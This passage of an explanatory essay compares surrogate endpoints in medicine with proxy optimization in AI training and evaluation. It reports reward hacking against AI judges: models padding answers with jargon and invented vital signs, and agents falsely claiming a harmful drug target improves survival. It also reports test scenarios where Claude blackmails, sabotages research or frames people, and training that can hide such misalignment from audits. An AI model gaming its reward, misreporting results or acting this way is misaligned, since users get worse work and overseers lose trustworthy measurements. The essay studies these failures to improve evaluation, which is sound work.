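| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Starting from (3, 3), maximizing the proxy causes a reversal, with value ending below where it began. Starting from (2, 2), value falls far from its peak but ends slightly above where it began, so maximizing the proxy is slightly better than doing nothing but much worse than stopping early.

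Neth's condition for a reversal, called Actual Balance, holds when some feature the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds at (3, 3), because the best attainable value with y at 0 is 4.25, but not at (2, 2). So the better things already are in ways the proxy ignores, the more there is to lose. A well-behaved AI model that a developer trains further on a narrow score may be closer to (3, 3) than to (2, 2).

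The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Neth notes that it does not show how soon value starts to fall. Neth also says that stopping when things get worse, the obvious defence, presumes that we can tell when they do. The model does not describe CAST, where the reversal happened in a different way. The harm there came from a drug's side effect, not from sacrificing one good thing to get more of another.

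### What happens when AI systems optimize proxies

AI researchers no longer have to rely on analogies, because they can watch this happen. In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found human ratings too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized language models against the small ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small reward model kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed

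R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. R starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that point R is negative, which would be a reversal. Gao and colleagues emphasize the fall from the peak, which by itself is like the (2, 2) case.

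"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calculates that normally distributed noise could not explain the fall in the gold score, because such noise would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the optimized answers were unlike those that the small reward models had learned from. CAST is therefore not the best medical parallel, because its drugs did harm at ordinary doses. Sodium fluoride may be closer, because bone density was probably no longer a good guide to the strength of the bone it produced.

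Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of retraining rounds, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, as well as rise and fall. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no damage.

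Scores have also peaked and then fallen with newer training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from an AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria, and had a stronger judge grade the models every 20 steps. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. This is a large loss, but it would be a reversal only if the final score were below the score before training. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Yang and colleagues reduced the fall by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick worked every time.

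Other results from 2026 do meet that standard. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, using an AI judge that scored how complete the notes were. They had first revised the judge's instructions using eight expert-style labels on typical notes. Training made the notes more complete, but the share with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The quality ratings came from a stronger AI model, not physicians, which is a real weakness, but invented vital signs are bad by any measure. When the researchers instead labeled eight notes that the judge was likely to overrate, the inventions became rarer than before training and quality rose slightly, to 0.658.

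*Better Call Reward* (2026) uses a firmer measure of the goal, the accuracy of a legal-reasoning model on 320 questions held out from training. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors, while its answers grew longer and filled with citations and legal jargon. In a smaller sample, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, so the damage did not require prolonged optimization.

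A better judge does not always prevent a reversal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that strong judges that followed a list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the original model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the original won on 78.4% of prompts. The list omitted important ways for an answer to be bad, which closely matches premise 2 of the argument. The judges in this study were also AI models.

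The clearest case of a proxy improving while its target does not is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI refused to misbehave reduced the misbehavior rate on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

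The developers then tried a different kind of training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data, the model did as well on the test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on an audit. The same improvement in the proxy therefore came with different audit results depending on how the developers had produced it, just as better cholesterol levels came with fewer deaths on simvastatin and more heart attacks on torcetrapib.

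## Validating surrogates in medicine and in AI evaluation

A trial of a single treatment can't show whether a surrogate is reliable, so medical statisticians compare many treatments. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) set out the method in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. They plot each randomized trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the clinical outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome, a property called trial-level surrogacy. Statisticians usually measure it with R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. R² runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

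The method gave a good result in colon cancer. Sargent and colleagues (2005) pooled 18 trials of treatment after surgery, with 20,898 patients, to test whether three-year survival without a recurrence could replace five-year overall survival. Across the trials, treatment effects on the two measures had a correlation of 0.92 (an R² of about 0.85). The two measures led to the same conclusion about the treatment in 23 of 25 comparisons.

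### Why the points are trials and not patients

A correlation across patients compares sicker people with less sick people, but a regulator needs to compare treatments. Schultzberg proves that even meeting the Prentice criteria, which require the surrogate to capture a treatment's whole effect, isn't enough to predict whether a new treatment will help. In the example used, each of a series of drugs raises a marker by 1 or 2 units and changes health by +1 or −1, entirely through the marker. The size of the marker effect is unrelated to the direction of the health effect. The marker meets the Prentice criteria in every trial, but someone who learns that a new drug raised the marker by 2 units still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether it helps. Conversely, every drug's effect on the surrogate can equal its effect on the outcome even when the surrogate fails the criteria in every trial.

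A line fitted to trials of one drug class may not predict outcomes for another. Drugs in the same class tend to have similar effects beyond the marker, which shift all the points by a similar amount, so the line still predicts well within that class. A new class brings different extra effects. Statin trials, for example, could not have revealed what torcetrapib did besides improving cholesterol, however many were run.

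Mixing classes of interventions can also create a relationship that doesn't exist within any of them. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the average effects on the surrogate and the outcome are both −3 in one class and both +3 in the other. Within each class, the effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is 0. Pooling the classes gives each measure a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and the pair a covariance of 9, so R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. The 0.81 reflects only that one class is better than the other, so it doesn't help someone choose between two treatments of the same class.

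### Accelerated approval

Trial-level evidence requires many completed trials, and patients with a fatal disease often can't wait for them. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

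*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, while 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still unresolved.

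The gap between 43% and 63% exists partly because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Of 48 conversions in the wider study, 21 were based on the time before the cancer progressed and 7 on how tumours responded. Some of those drugs may well prolong life, so the 43% figure, which includes only demonstrated benefits, probably understates the share of drugs that have a real benefit.

The case for the pathway is that it allows smaller, cheaper trials and gets good drugs to patients years earlier. The FDA approved imatinib in 2001 because the drug cleared signs of chronic myeloid leukaemia from patients' blood and bone marrow. Later follow-up showed that most patients who took it lived for many years.

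The case against accelerated approval is that patients may spend years on drugs that don't work, and that a company already selling a drug has less reason to hurry the trial that could remove it from the market. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 because it appeared to reduce premature births. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. Some drugs may also do harm. The FDA approved umbralisib for two lymphomas in 2021 because it shrank tumours, but the drug left the market the next year after a trial in a related cancer suggested it might increase deaths. In 2022 Congress responded to the delays by letting the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval.

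The pathway makes sense only if someone finishes the confirmatory trials and acts on the results. Companies that release AI products on the basis of test scores face a similar choice about whether to follow up, usually without a regulator requiring them to.

### Deciding when a test score is enough

A company that runs a chatbot changes it often, for example by rewriting its instructions or replacing the underlying model. It can quickly score each change on a fixed set of tasks, or it can run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when the score alone is enough, and treats each change as the equivalent of a clinical trial. The table lists four kinds of validity that people might claim for such a score.

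| Level | What researchers compare | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Output | An AI judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on the same answers | Whether the judge grades single answers well |
| Cross-system | Test scores and human preferences across different models | Whether the test ranks models well |
| Unit | The surrogate and the outcome for the same user within one experiment | Whether the surrogate captures the change's whole effect (the Prentice question) |
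| Trial | The effects of many changes on the score and on the outcome | Whether a gain in the score predicts a real gain |

Developers usually check a judge against human verdicts, or a benchmark against human rankings. To decide whether to release a change, they need trial-level evidence, which shows how well a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome they care about. They can get this evidence only from past changes for which they measured both effects.

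Under Schultzberg's rule, a team ships a change without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to help is at most some limit, such as 10%. The team drops the change if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test in all other cases. The running example is a customer-support agent. The score is the share of replies that correctly resolve a ticket, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays solved for a week without human help. The example uses an R² of 0.6.

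Suppose a change raises the score by 2.94 percentage points. With the example's other settings, the predicted real gain is about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. That leaves a 10% chance of no gain or a loss, so 2.94 is the threshold for shipping. The threshold for killing a change is a fall of 3.02 points. Under this rule, 14% of changes ship and 6% are killed, so 80% still need the live experiment even with a fairly good surrogate.

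### Errors in the measurements

The company has to estimate R² from imperfect records, and random error in them makes a good surrogate look poor. In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the recorded variation in the score is real. For the outcome, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so only 50% is real. The R² in the raw records is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, when the true value is 0.6. A team that relied on the 0.24 might discard a useful test. The company can correct the estimate by subtracting the known error variances before calculating R².

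That correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If a company computes both from the same user sessions, the errors may be correlated. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 inflated the estimated R² from 0.6 to 0.98, and 11.6% of shipped changes failed to help, above the promised 10%. Hidden differences between changes raised the failure rate more. When one change in five followed a weaker relationship, the estimate of R² was almost right (0.34 against a true 0.33), but 26% of shipped changes failed to help. This is the same problem as with drug classes, except that here the analysts don't know there are two classes.

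An AI judge can cause a different error, which more data won't remove. Suppose the old version answers 63% of tasks correctly and the new version 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either version. It recognizes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes the new style. The pass rates are:

- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
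- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Testing on more tasks would only make the team surer of the wrong answer. If the judge were equally inaccurate on both versions, the measured gain would shrink but still be positive. To find out whether it is, the team needs to compare the judge's ratings with human labels on a sample of answers from both versions, not just the old one.

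### Why the rule needs audits

Schultzberg argues for testing a random share of the shipped changes anyway, based on a proof that without these audits, the remaining A/B tests are compatible with any failure rate among the shipped changes, from 0% to 100%.

In a simulation, large gains in the score begin to come with worse outcomes partway through, as they might if developers had learned to exploit the test. After that point, about 31% of shipped changes fail to help, or roughly 6 per round of 150 candidates. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests caught the problem in 1.7% of runs, while auditing 40% of the changes due to ship caught it in 96%, typically after three or four rounds. Auditing 40% takes substantial resources, and the best rate is an open question, but accelerated approval is more demanding because it requires a confirmatory trial for every drug.

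### What happened with real headlines

Schultzberg also applied the rule to public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked.

The corrected R² was 0.023, so the clarity score predicted almost nothing about clicks. Both effects had been measured fairly precisely, so noise does not explain the weak relationship. Under the rule, a headline could ship without an A/B test only if its score rose by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 headlines went to a test.

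It is reassuring that the rule screened out a bad surrogate, but this was an easy case. A headline that withholds the point may get more clicks because it is unclear. The paper has no real example in which following the rule leads to shipping anything, so the evidence that it works when the surrogate is good comes from simulations. Clicks and solved support tickets are also commercial outcomes, so none of this tests whether an AI system is aligned, and a click is itself only a proxy for whether the reader got something worthwhile.

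Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, apply the surrogate idea to scores that rate how an AI agent goes about a task. Their agents wrote software tests meant to detect a known bug. A visible check showed whether a test failed on the faulty code, as it should. To meet the hidden outcome, the test also had to pass once the real fix was in place and keep failing after an unrelated change. Only 28.8% of the tests that passed the visible check met the hidden outcome as well.

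They then tested whether adding an AI judge's score for the agent's working process improved predictions of the hidden outcome based on the visible result and the cost. Scores from four smaller judges brought no clear improvement. The largest judge's score raised the AUC (the chance that a prediction ranks a random success above a random failure) by 0.050. Most of that gain disappeared once the prediction also used simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read. This is evidence about individual runs, much like a correlation across patients, so even the largest judge's result doesn't show that training agents to score higher would produce better tests.

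### Repairing a judge before training on it

If a developer plans to train on a judge's score, it would be better to find the judge's mistakes first. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a way to choose which outputs experts should label. In their clinical-notes experiment, notes with three or more invented vital signs were so rare before training that a random sample of eight would have about an 88% chance of including none, so experts would probably miss the problem.

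In envelope sampling, the researchers look for problems in the kinds of outputs that training is likely to produce. They first optimize a temporary model for the flawed judge. They sample its outputs, giving extra weight to the rarer ones, and have experts label a few. They then use the labels to correct the judge before training the original model on the corrected score.

The reasoning behind this is a bound on how much quality training can lose compared with training on the true goal:

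loss ≤ (β / 2) × C × V

Here β is how hard the training optimizes, and V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs the experts labeled. C is the largest factor by which training could make any output more common than it was in the labeled sample. C is huge if experts almost never see an output that training makes common. Envelope sampling makes the worst-case C as small as possible, assuming the original judge is not too far from the truth. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

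With eight labels chosen this way, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs fell to 1.0% after training, instead of rising to 19.8%. In a second experiment, which had a firmer measure of truth, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing for the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on typical answers, but 2.1% after 256 envelope labels.

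The trivia test was artificially simple, since the model could choose only between the right answer and the user's, and the researchers calculated the effect of training instead of training the model. But the principle should apply in other settings. A sample of the model's current outputs may be a poor guide to the outputs that training will favour, just as data on untreated patients may be a poor guide to what a marker means in patients taking a new drug.

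### Whether AI agents notice a harmful surrogate

AI agents are also starting to do the kind of medical research in which surrogates mislead people. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents simulated medical databases, each with 54,000 patients, and asked which proteins a heart drug should target. Each of the 20 simulated worlds contained a decoy protein that improves heart images but shortens survival. The agents had death records and, in two-thirds of the episodes, a budget for simulated experiments. The more expensive experiments reliably reported five-year survival.

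The agents proposed the harmful protein as a target in 89 of 540 episodes, and in 22 of those they wrongly claimed that acting on it would also improve survival. Claude Opus 5 made this claim in 6 of its 60 episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 5 each, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS-20B in 3 each. The other four agents (Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, GLM-4-32B, Qwen3-8B and Devstral Small) never made it.

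A low error count doesn't always mean good judgment. Devstral Small gave no usable answer in 54 of its 60 episodes. Opus 5 proposed the protein most often, in 44 episodes, but in 30 of these it correctly marked the protein as bad for survival. The instructions also warned every agent that some markers improve the measurement while harming the patient, and that calling such a target beneficial was the worst error. Agents without that warning might do worse. Margolis and colleagues could get an exact count of these errors because they built the worlds and knew what each protein did.

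### Which AI safety questions qualify

Outside a simulation, trial-level validation requires many comparable interventions with observed outcomes. Some safety questions meet both conditions. A developer that adjusts a chatbot's filters every week could record how each adjustment changed a safety test score and the rate of confirmed harmful answers in live use. The same method would work for tests of false medical claims and needless refusals, if reviewers can recognize them and they are common enough to count, and for tests of cheating by coding agents, if hidden tests reveal it.

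Tests of a model's values are harder to validate. Researchers could train small models in a hundred ways and check whether each method's effect on a quick test predicts its effect on a thorough audit. Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of a few kinds of training data for Claude was a small version of this. A larger study would be practical and probably worthwhile. But an audit is also a proxy, so a good result would be like a good result from a confirmatory cancer drug trial that measured tumour growth and not survival. The result also might not carry over to a much more capable model, which could be more like a new class of drug than another drug of the same class.

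The risk of a catastrophe meets neither condition. Developers release few major models, and nobody can wait for a series of disasters to see which scores predicted them. Clean test runs give only limited reassurance about rare events. If none of 3,000 independent runs goes wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs). Even that limit assumes the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. A confirmatory trial after release can't settle the matter, because it would have to count actual disasters.
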